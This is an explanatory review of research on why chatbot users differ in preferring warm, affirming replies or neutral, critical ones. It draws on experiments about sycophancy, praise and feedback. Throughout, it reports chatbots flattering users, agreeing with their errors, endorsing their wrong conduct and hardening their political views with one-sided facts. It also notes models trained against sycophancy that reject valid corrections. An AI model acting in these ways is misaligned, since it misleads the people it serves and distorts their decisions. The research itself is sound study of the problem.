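# Why users differ in their preference for warm, flattering chatbots or neutral, critical ones

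## What warmth, flattery and criticism mean in a chatbot's reply

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers people in ordinary language. These three run on large language models, systems that have learned to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Each also has a persona, a consistent manner and character that regular users come to recognise. Companies shape the persona through training and written instructions, but users disagree about what it should be. Some want encouragement and agreement, while others want a plain answer that includes objections and are annoyed by compliments from a machine. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*).

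Flattery and excessive agreement are different faults, and a chatbot can be friendly without either. Suppose a user writes that they are leaving their job at the end of May to work as a freelance designer. They have savings for three months, and their first client has work for them from October. The savings will run out at the end of August, leaving nothing to live on in September. Here are four possible replies.

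| | Affirms the plan | Challenges the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I can hear how much this means to you. You're right to go now: there's money behind you and a client waiting." | "I can hear how much this means to you, and I'd like it to work. The dates worry me, though. Your savings end in August and the client starts in October. Could you stay on until September?" |
| Plain | "The plan is sound. Savings cover the start and a client is in place." | "The savings end in August and the client starts in October. Keep the job until September or find summer work." |

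Warmth is friendliness and expressed care in how a reply is worded, whether or not the reply agrees with the user. Both warm replies have it, but only the critical one would stop the user from resigning too early. The plain affirming reply is as wrong as the warm affirming one, and its plain tone may make it more believable.

Any of the four replies, even the bluntest, could open with praise such as "You obviously have a head for business." If the facts don't support the praise, it is flattery. Emotional expressiveness can also be added or left out. "I'm so excited for you!" attributes a feeling to the chatbot, while the warm challenging reply shows care without exclamation marks. Some chatbots go further and act as social companions, claiming experiences of their own and building a bond with the user, which researchers call relationship-seeking.

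Researchers can also change how much a model praises users with little effect on how often it agrees with their errors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simple sums and facts. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over replies with a behaviour and over replies without it, and used the difference as a direction for that behaviour. Adding the praise direction to the model's activity while it wrote produced more praise but hardly changed how often it agreed with users' errors. Adding the direction for agreeing with errors hardly changed the amount of praise. The pattern held in models from the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers wrote the praise in their training examples themselves, and it was crude ("You are fantastic"), so the result is better supported for effusive praise than for subtle compliments.

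How much praise is too much depends on who receives it and for what. "Great job" is fair praise for a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but excessive for an engineer who does the same. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score the praise in a reply, estimate how much the user's contribution and expected ability would justify, and count only the excess. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies to moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies to chemistry questions. The threshold is still a matter of judgement. Two experienced schoolteachers, given a bare definition of praise, agreed only moderately about which replies overdid it (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and agreed less with the researchers. Some of the disagreement about flattering chatbots is therefore probably about how much praise is deserved.

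Experiments on users seldom separate these qualities as clearly as the four replies above. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) comes closest. In that study, 224 people discussed driverless cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either adapted its opinion to the user's or kept giving both sides, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. But the complimentary chatbots were instructed to use a warm tone, praise and phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", so they also expressed agreement, which the design was meant to vary separately. The neutral manner was also more formal. If users trust one manner more than the other, nobody can tell from this design whether warmth, praise or informality is the reason.

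In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's stance while keeping its tone instructions the same. They compared a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with the user and supported their view, with a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of their studies added a challenging chatbot, which questioned the user's view and offered counterarguments. In one of the five studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, and those who got the sycophantic one rated it higher for understanding and care. People seem to take agreement as kindness, so their ratings of a chatbot's warmth are a poor guide to how warm its wording is. A study that relies only on such ratings may be measuring stance.

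In an experiment that Ye and colleagues summarise, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot's validating language and one-sided facts separately. Validation mainly raised people's enjoyment and their opinion of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

### When agreement is sycophantic

Sycophancy means agreeing with, affirming or praising a user when this is not warranted. A model is sycophantic if it gets 18 − 12 right when asked neutrally but answers 5 to a user who believes the answer is 5. If the user believes the answer is 6, the model can agree just as fully without being sycophantic. Similarly, if the designer in the job example had savings for eight months and a signed contract from October, the affirming replies would be accurate, and a chatbot that still warned about September would be making up a problem.

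Training a model to resist its users can also make it reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then supplied the correct answer and added "I am not sure". Models that had just been trained on anti-sycophancy examples accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across several methods. It traces this to an overlap between the parts of the network involved in giving way to pressure and those that help a model revise its answer on good evidence. This seems at odds with the clean separation reported in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, since agreeing with a claim in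 the opening message is simpler than deciding whether a user's objection contains anything new.

Many conversations have no correct answer against which to check a chatbot's reply. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive or uncritical alignment with the user, whether with their facts, judgements or feelings. A chatbot that confirms that Sydney is the capital of Australia is being sycophantic about facts. The paper's example for judgements is a student who fails an exam, declares their whole future ruined, and is told "You're probably right". That reply is sycophantic even though it isn't pleasant. In the example for feelings, a chatbot tells someone furious with a colleague that they are absolutely right to be that angry. The paper contrasts this with empathy, which aims to understand the person. "I understand why you feel that way"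 acknowledges the anger without judging whether the colleague deserved it.

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, whether or not the user is right, so someone who prefers the study's sycophantic chatbot may sometimes be preferring accurate agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares replies that affirm the user's actions in a conflict with replies that match what most people would think of those actions.

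Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims and 12 with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language 0.21, close to neutral. Nearly all the researchers (94.3%) considered sycophancy a significant problem, but any two of them were likely to rate the same behaviour quite differently. This disagreement over what counts as sycophancy also affects benchmark rankings. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to false rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice, ranks it as the least.

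### The Social Sycophancy Scale

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure of sycophancy that doesn't require a correct answer, so they asked what onlookers perceive. They drew nine candidate features, including hedging and deference to authority, from research papers and dictionary definitions, and wrote 30 statements to cover them. In their first study, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how well each statement described the chatbot. The researchers used factor analysis, which identifies statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and cut the list to 16.

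A second group of 291 people rated new conversations, this time with a chatbot instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. Eight statements remained, in three clusters. A third group of 295 people produced acceptably similar clusters.

Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint, not disagreeing and not questioning assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor. Excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user. Participants also rated how much they trusted the chatbot, how much they liked it (for example, whether it "could be a friend of mine") and whether they would use it. Correlations can range from −1 to 1, and those below list the second study's figure before the third's.

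| Facet | Trust | Liking | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 / −0.34 | −0.20 / −0.27 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| Whole scale | −0.08 / −0.11 | −0.02 / −0.05 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

Obsequiousness goes with lower ratings of a chatbot, and excitement goes with higher ones. The two cancel out, so scores on the whole sycophancy scale have almost no relation to how people feel about the chatbot. Liking sycophancy is therefore not a single preference, since a person may enjoy an enthusiastic chatbot, dislike a fawning one and have no settled feeling about being agreed with.

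The correlations are modest and do not show causation. "Excessive flattery" is already a negative judgment, so a reader who distrusts the chatbot may be quicker to tick it. Excitement is the least obviously sycophantic of the three, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that it matters least to the concept. Chatbots told to flatter and those told to challenge differed hugely on agreement but only moderately on excitement. A larger limitation is that participants judged other people's conversations. The recipient may think praise is fair when an onlooker finds it excessive, and Rehani and colleagues expect onlookers to judge more harshly.

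Three language models also applied the scale to 838 conversations. They easily told the two sorts of chatbot apart, but their ratings also showed a very large difference in excitement, where human readers' ratings had shown a moderate one. Automated ratings of manner, which are cheap and increasingly common, may blur distinctions that matter to users.

### Terms used in the experiments

Most results in this field are given as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how much validation and recognition they got from the chatbot, and ratings were higher for the sycophantic version than for the neutral one (d = 0.73). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group gave a higher rating than about 77%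 of the neutral group. In their three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), so the two groups' scores overlap almost entirely.

Both of those results come from between-person comparisons, in which different people use different chatbots. Such a comparison can show that a manner raises ratings on average, but not whether everyone's ratings rose a little or a few people's rose a lot. In a within-person comparison, the same people try every version. Ibrahim and colleagues did this in their last study, where 500 people talked briefly to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, in random order and without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with.

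A moderator is a trait or circumstance that strengthens, weakens or reverses an effect for some people. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the chatbot's manner moderated the effect of adapting to the user's opinion. Adapting raised the chatbot's perceived authenticity from 3.71 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale when its manner was neutral, but lowered it from 4.03 to 3.55 when its manner was complimentary. Personality, experience with chatbots or the task could also be moderators, and explaining why users differ largely means finding them.

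Stated preference is what people say they want from a chatbot when asked in general. Chosen preference is what they pick or rate higher after seeing or using the alternatives. The two can differ. In the first study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people attached much less importance to emotional support from an AI system than from someone close to them (d = 0.77). In their last study, a majority picked the sycophantic chatbot, and those who did tended to say that it understood them best. Different people answered different questions in the two studies, so the contrast is only suggestive.

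Preference data are records of which of two or more replies a person judged better. Developers use them to train a reward model, which scores new replies, and those scores then guide the chatbot's own training. Preference fine-tuning is the general name for further training of this sort, which makes a chatbot produce more of what people preferred. Suppose a rater sees the warm, affirming reply to the designer beside the plain, challenging one and clicks on the warm one. The record contains only the click, so the reward model is trained on the same data whether the rater liked the tone, wanted to hear that the plan was sound, or missed the gap in September.

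## How many people choose the agreeable chatbot

In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 273 of 500 American adults (54.6%) chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one. Each participant discussed a problem of their own with all three unlabelled chatbots, for three turns each, and then picked one to continue with.

The other 227 participants split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging chatbots. This follows from the chi-squared statistic of 103.35 that Ibrahim and colleagues report. With no preference, each chatbot would get about 166.7 of the 500 choices. The statistic is the sum of each chatbot's squared difference from that number, divided by 166.7. The sycophantic chatbot's 273 choices contribute 67.8, and 125 and 102 are the only whole numbers that add up to 227 and account for the rest. The calculation doesn't show which alternative got the 125,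 but one was the first choice of 25% of participants and the other of about 20%, compared with about 55% for the sycophantic chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that people would choose the sycophantic chatbot more than a third of the time, the rate expected by chance with three options. The result was far above that, but only just a majority. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be between about 50% and 59%. People were no more likely to choose the chatbot they had tried first, and the topic they discussed made no detectable difference.

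More than 54.6% of participants might choose the sycophantic chatbot if there were only one alternative. Everyone who chose it preferred it to both alternatives, and some of those who chose the neutral chatbot would presumably pick the sycophantic one over the challenging one. If the challenging chatbot were the only alternative, the sycophantic chatbot's share among these participants could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 80%.

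A single choice also doesn't show whether someone had a firm preference or hardly any. Three turns give people little basis for choosing, and some may have picked more or less at random. Random picks would be split about equally among the three chatbots, and the least popular one got 20.4%, so at most roughly 61% of participants could have picked at random. In that extreme case, only about 34% would have had a real preference for the sycophantic chatbot, and 5% for one of the others.

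### The reasons people gave

People probably did not choose mostly at random, because the reasons they gave differed according to which chatbot they had picked. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than either of the other groups to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

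The three groups did not differ detectably in how often they cited the most useful advice as a reason for their choice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. But the comparison shows only that feeling understood sets this group apart from the others, and its members may have thought the advice was good too. People also gave their reasons after choosing, and they may not know exactly what swayed them.

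All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic chatbot had a written instruction to behave that way. GPT-4o tends to affirm people even without such an instruction, so the researchers ran each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model again to remove any remaining validating or affirming language. The challenging chatbot's conversation began with a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

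All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but the pass that removed validating language may also have removed phrases such as "that sounds hard", which acknowledge a feeling without endorsing anyone's view. If so, some people who chose the sycophantic chatbot were choosing it for its warmth. An experiment with a warm but challenging chatbot, like the one that asks the freelance designer about September, could show how many.

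### What people want from a chatbot and what they get

Two of the earlier studies by Ibrahim and colleagues compare the support people want from an AI system with the support a sycophantic chatbot gives them. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be when discussing it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to rate support from either someone close to them or an AI system. In the second, the 391 people who had used the sycophantic or neutral chatbot rated it on the same four kinds of support.

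The table gives the effect sizes from both studies. Its last column converts the second study's results into how often a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the other chatbot.

| Kind of support | Valued more from a close person than from AI (d) | Rated higher from the sycophantic chatbot than from the neutral one (d) | Pairs in which the sycophantic chatbot's user rates higher |
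|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Certainty (confidence, clear next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 | 61% |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 | 52% |

People value emotional and esteem support much more from a friend or relative than from AI. The sycophantic chatbot's largest advantage over the neutral one was also in these two kinds of support. The two chatbots were rated equally on information, so people who came for practical advice did not notice any loss from being agreed with. The ratings measure people's impressions and do not show whether the advice was equally good.

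The first study compares AI with people, not one kind of chatbot with another, so it can't show that people say they want a plain adviser and then choose a flatterer. Someone can care far more about a sister's sympathy than about a chatbot's and still prefer a sympathetic chatbot to an impartial one. The study also doesn't show how many people would ask for a neutral chatbot if someone described all three to them.

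### What an average rating hides

The figure of 65% for emotional support means that if we paired a random user of each chatbot, the user of the sycophantic one would report more understanding and care in about 65 pairs out of 100. The user of the neutral chatbot would report more in the other 35, and the split would be 50-50 if the two chatbots had the same effect. The figure does not measure the share of people who prefer the sycophantic chatbot. It comes from the effect size of 0.54, assuming that ratings in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The gap between two people's ratings has √2 times the spread of one person's rating. Dividing 0.54 by √2 gives 0.38, and 65% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.38.

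However, each pair contains two different people, because each person rated only one chatbot. Some people give higher ratings than others, whatever they are rating. Suppose five people could rate both chatbots out of 7. Here are two ways their ratings might turn out.

| Person | Neutral chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot, if tastes are alike | Sycophantic chatbot, if tastes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 7 |
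| B | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 5 |

If tastes are alike, all five people rate the sycophantic chatbot one point higher than the neutral one. If tastes differ, A and B like it far more, while C, D and E like it slightly less, so three of the five would choose the neutral chatbot. In both columns, the sycophantic chatbot's ratings are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the average is 4 for the neutral chatbot and 5 for the sycophantic one, and d is 0.63. An experiment in which each person uses only one chatbot produces only the two lists of ratings, so it can't show whether tastes are alike or differ.

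A company choosing one manner for all its users can pick the chatbot with the higher average if their tastes are alike. But if tastes differ as in the last column, a few enthusiasts account for that chatbot's lead, and most users would prefer the other one. Testing whether users' traits change the effect can help to find such groups. For people's opinions of the chatbot, though, Ibrahim and colleagues found no trait that clearly changed it, nor did one emerge in the *Science* experiments below.

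The study in which people tried all three chatbots does not have this problem, since each participant made their own choice. Its result lies between the two imagined cases, with a small majority (54.6%) choosing the sycophantic chatbot. It doesn't show whether the people who chose that chatbot, or those who turned it down, had a strong preference or only a slight one.

### Ratings when the alternative is disapproval

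The largest set of ratings comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Its three experiments had 2,405 participants in total, all in the United States. Each participant got a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done in a conflict with someone.

In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four situations taken from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the person in the wrong each time, while GPT-4o had taken the person's side. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied the style of the reply, which was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the second, 801 people read the machine-like replies, and the researchers told some that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. In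 the third, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

The affirming replies got higher ratings in all three. The table shows by how much, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Trust in its ability | Trust in its integrity | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied style (804 people) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
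| Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

In the second experiment, people who believed that a human had written the reply were 0.67 points more willing to return than people who believed it came from AI. Being affirmed had a larger effect, raising willingness to return by 0.96 points.

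The differences are smallest in the live chats, which are also the best guide to how people react to a chatbot's view of their own lives. The affirming chatbot raised willingness to return by 0.61 points (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.88). With 800 people in two groups of about the same size, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about two points, which makes d roughly 0.3. If a random user of the affirming chatbot were paired with a random user of the disapproving one, the first would be more willing to return about 58% of the time. Users of the disapproving chatbot also leaned towards returning. The 0.61-point gain was an increase of 13%, so they must have averaged about 4.7 out of 7, which is above the midpoint.

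Warm wording had much less effect than affirmation. In the first experiment, the warm, human-like style had no significant effect of its own on quality, trust or willingness to return. It made a difference only to trust in the chatbot's integrity, which affirmation raised less when the reply was also warm. This suggests people were responding mainly to the chatbot's judgment of them. But they were reading one reply about an invented situation, and warmth may matter more over a long conversation about a real one.

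Persuasion may also partly explain the higher quality ratings. After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about a point more "in the right" than those who had talked to the disapproving one. Someone who leaves a chat convinced that they behaved well has good reason to think the advice was sound. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. Participants in that study had three chatbots to compare, and a one-sided adviser may be easier to recognise next to one that disagrees.

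These experiments compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones and had no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The results alone therefore can't show whether people are drawn to a chatbot that takes their side or put off by one that tells them they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that people are drawn to the one that takes their side, since their sycophantic chatbot also did better than one that took no side. Dislike of criticism may still add to the difference when the other chatbot disapproves.

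### Agreeable chatbots and ordinary ones

Most people who use a chatbot have not asked it to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Hall and Hart compared three chatbots in an experiment published online in October 2026 by the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. One was instructed to affirm users' thinking, another was instructed to challenge it, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings. The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of the chatbots. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes the design and the main results.

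People who talked to the affirming chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign that they were thinking harder. The ordinary chatbot's results were similar to the affirming one's for attraction, enjoyment and depth of thinking.

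Lee's article, on a Korean blog that discloses its use of AI in writing, gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so they can't be compared with the other figures. The differences still show that the answer depends on what researchers ask. The affirming chatbot would come out ahead if they counted people who enjoyed the conversation, and the challenging one would if they counted people who felt they had learned something. The learning was self-reported, and longer messages are only an indirect sign of thought. Neither measure shows whether anyone went on to handle their relationship better.

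If ordinary chatbots already affirm people about as much as the sycophantic versions do, most users are choosing whether to give up a manner they are used to. In the live chats of the *Science* experiments, the researchers matched the sycophantic chatbot to leading commercial systems in how often it endorsed what users had done, so the 54.6% who picked it may have been choosing something familiar.

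### Where the majority may not hold

All the percentages above come from American adults, and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Both they and the *Science* team warn that people in countries with other social customs may react differently. The conversations were mostly short, with three turns for each chatbot in the choice study and eight in the live chats. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding, but they each used only one chatbot and never got to choose.

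The chatbots' behaviour was also artificial. A model told to find flaws in everything a person writes may be more tiresome than one that objects only when it has a reason to. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their studies between January and April 2026, using a version of GPT-4o that was already more than a year old. A newer model might disagree more skilfully, and more people might then choose it.

How many people choose the agreeable chatbot probably depends most on the subject of the conversation. Every experiment so far in this comparison dealt with personal advice, where many people want comfort as well as an answer. This is a common use of chatbots. In a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 44.1% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. But people also ask chatbots about money, work and facts, and the preference for agreeable chatbots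 may disappear in those conversations.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences, including some that were moral and some with an objectively right answer. The chatbot that advised them was measurably sycophantic, both flattering them and offering more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved people away from their first inclination, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. A more sycophantic version moved them less, and participants did not prefer greater sycophancy.

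This seems to conflict with the majority that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but the difference in tasks may explain why. A person deciding how to invest has more use for information than for sympathy. The two experiments also used different baselines. Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already about as sycophantic as other leading models, so participants could turn down extra sycophancy and still get a lot of it. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their sycophantic chatbot with one from which they had removed the usual affirmation. People may want roughly as much agreement as today's chatbots give them, in which case they would miss it if it were removed but see little point in more.

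## Why praise from a chatbot pleases some people and irritates others

Psychologists studied how people respond to praise and criticism long before chatbots existed, and four of their explanations could account for the disagreement among chatbot users. Researchers have tested some of these with chatbots, while others rest on experiments about feedback between people.

| Explanation | Prediction | Where researchers have tested it |
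|---|---|---|
| Self-image | Praise pleases most people, but those who doubt themselves get less from it | Dozens of experiments with people; chatbot experiments bear only on the first half |
| Expertise | Beginners want to hear what they did well, and experts what they did badly | Experiments with people |
| Sincerity | Praise pleases until it seems automatic or looks like a tactic | A 1997 experiment with a computer, one with chatbots, and users' own accounts |
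| Resistance to pressure | People reject a correction that sounds like an order, even a correct one | Experiments with people, and one with chatbots and imagined situations |

### Raising a self-image or confirming it

People like to think well of themselves, a motive that psychologists call self-enhancement, and this draws them to praise. William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a competing motive called self-verification, which is the desire to have others see us as we see ourselves, even when that view is unflattering. A stable view of themselves helps people predict how others will behave, so an opinion that contradicts it is unsettling.

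The two motives lead to the same reaction to praise in people who think well of themselves, but to different reactions in people who don't. Suppose a user is convinced that they write badly, and a chatbot calls their essay excellent. Self-enhancement implies that the user will be pleased, while self-verification implies that they will distrust the compliment and perhaps look for a harsher reader.

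In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy*, Kwang and Swann (2010) pooled experiments that measured both people's views of themselves and their reactions to positive and negative feedback. They counted a general preference for positive feedback as self-enhancement, and any extra preference for it among people with positive self-views, compared with people with negative ones, as self-verification. The same results can show both, as in these invented ratings (out of 7) of two comments on an essay.

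| The writer's own view | Liking for a comment that praises | Liking for a comment that criticises | Advantage of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I write well" | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| "I write badly" | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Both writers prefer praise, but it is worth three points to the confident one and only one point to the other. Evidence of self-verification may therefore mean only that people who doubt themselves get less out of praise, not that they want criticism.

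The next table gives the average correlations that Kwang and Swann found. A correlation of 0.29 between the kind of feedback and people's feelings corresponds to a d of about 0.6 if half the people get each kind.

| Reaction | Experiments | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the feedback or its source | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Judgements, such as whether the feedback is accurate | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
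| Choice of feedback or of who gives it | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Praise affected people's feelings more uniformly than their judgements. Seih et al. (2013) summarise the result that people felt better after positive feedback even if they viewed themselves negatively. A user who thinks they write badly may therefore enjoy the chatbot's compliment without believing it.

The contrast is less clear in the detailed results. "Judgements" covers both how accurate people think feedback is and whether they credit themselves or their circumstances for a result. Self-verification was clearly stronger for credit (0.27 against 0.14), but the two motives were almost equal for accuracy (0.33 and 0.31). They were also almost equal for how much people were drawn to whoever gave the feedback (0.35 and 0.34), and this attraction may be the best guide to whether someone will like a chatbot.

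Swann was also assessing his own theory, and the choice of experiments affected the results somewhat. Self-verification led on judgements by 0.25 to 0.19 before he and Kwang removed the experiments they considered unfair tests. Ayduk et al., in *Consistency over flattery*, raise an objection in favour of self-verification. The research on feelings had relied entirely on what people reported, so they looked for self-verification in behaviour and less conscious reactions instead.

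People seem to give up self-verification when a critic might reject them. In one experiment, which Kwang and Swann left out of their averages because the critical evaluator also rejected people, the self-verification effect reversed to −0.62. In many secure marriages, where rejection is unlikely, people prefer a spouse whose opinion of them matches their own. Finkelstein, Fishbach and Tu found in *When friends exchange negative feedback* that friends and colleagues also ask for more negative feedback as their relationship deepens. A chatbot can't leave its user, so if these results carry over, people who doubt themselves should feel able to choose a critical one.

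Confident people can find praise excessive too. In a study of couples that Kwang and Swann describe, people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who thought extremely highly of them. The theory also concerns a person's view of the specific quality being judged, not their general self-esteem. A programmer who is confident in their code but not their writing might accept a compliment on a function and distrust one on a cover letter.

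The chatbot evidence doesn't offer much support for self-verification. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum. People who were isolated, dealing with trauma or low in self-esteem often valued ChatGPT's validation. On a simple reading of Swann's theory, those with low self-esteem should have been the most suspicious of it. But the validation they defended often concerned feelings and effort, such as the courage it takes to ask for help. A person can accept such validation and still think they are bad at their job.

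### Validation, facts and the appearance of bias

A chatbot can raise a person's self-image by agreeing with their opinions, even without complimenting them. Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied this in three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about politics. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version that validated their view, a second with a version that questioned it, and a third with a version that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

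People preferred the agreeable chatbot to the disagreeable one and chose to interact with it. To test why, the third experiment had 1,183 participants talk to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot either agreed or disagreed with them, and it either gave facts to support its side or only validated or disputed their view.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that people enjoyed an agreeable chatbot because it validated them, while the one-sided facts it gave made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. People who got facts from an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who got facts from a disagreeable one. Without facts, the two kinds of chatbot left people equally extreme. The changes were small. Extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 after people talked to the agreeable chatbot, and extremity fell by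 2.28 points after they talked to the disagreeable one.

The qualities that make an agreeable chatbot enjoyable are largely separate from those that harden people's opinions. A chatbot that acknowledged why someone cares about gun control and then gave facts from both sides might keep much of its appeal.

Self-enhancement and self-verification could both explain the enjoyment, because a chatbot that tells someone their opinion is right makes them feel good and also confirms what they already believed. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to praise people for something they think they do badly. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. So people on average accepted some of the flattery, but an average can't show whether those with low self-regard did.

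Participants also saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Both had instructions to favor one side, so participants missed the bias only when the chatbot agreed with them. Someone who can't stand compliments may therefore be comfortable with a chatbot that shares their politics. Evidence from Rehani and colleagues' scale is consistent with this, as onlookers thought less of a fawning chatbot but were indifferent to an agreeing one.

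### Beginners and experts

Self-image theories treat feedback as a judgment of the person, but people also use it to improve. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, argue that how people use feedback changes with experience. Someone starting French is still deciding whether it is worth the effort and whether they can learn it, so hearing what they got right strengthens their commitment. An advanced student has settled that question and wants to know whether they are improving fast enough, so hearing their mistakes gives them a reason to work harder, while praise suggests that they can ease off.

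Finkelstein and Fishbach asked 87 American students to rate, from 1 to 7, their interest in two kinds of French teacher.

| Students | Teacher who stresses strengths | Teacher who stresses mistakes and how to fix them |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Advanced | 4.25 | 5.45 |

The advanced students clearly preferred the teacher who stressed mistakes. Beginners were equally interested in both teachers, so they wanted more encouragement than the advanced students did but were not averse to correction. The difference in the two groups' interest in correction (5.45 against 4.92) could be due to chance.

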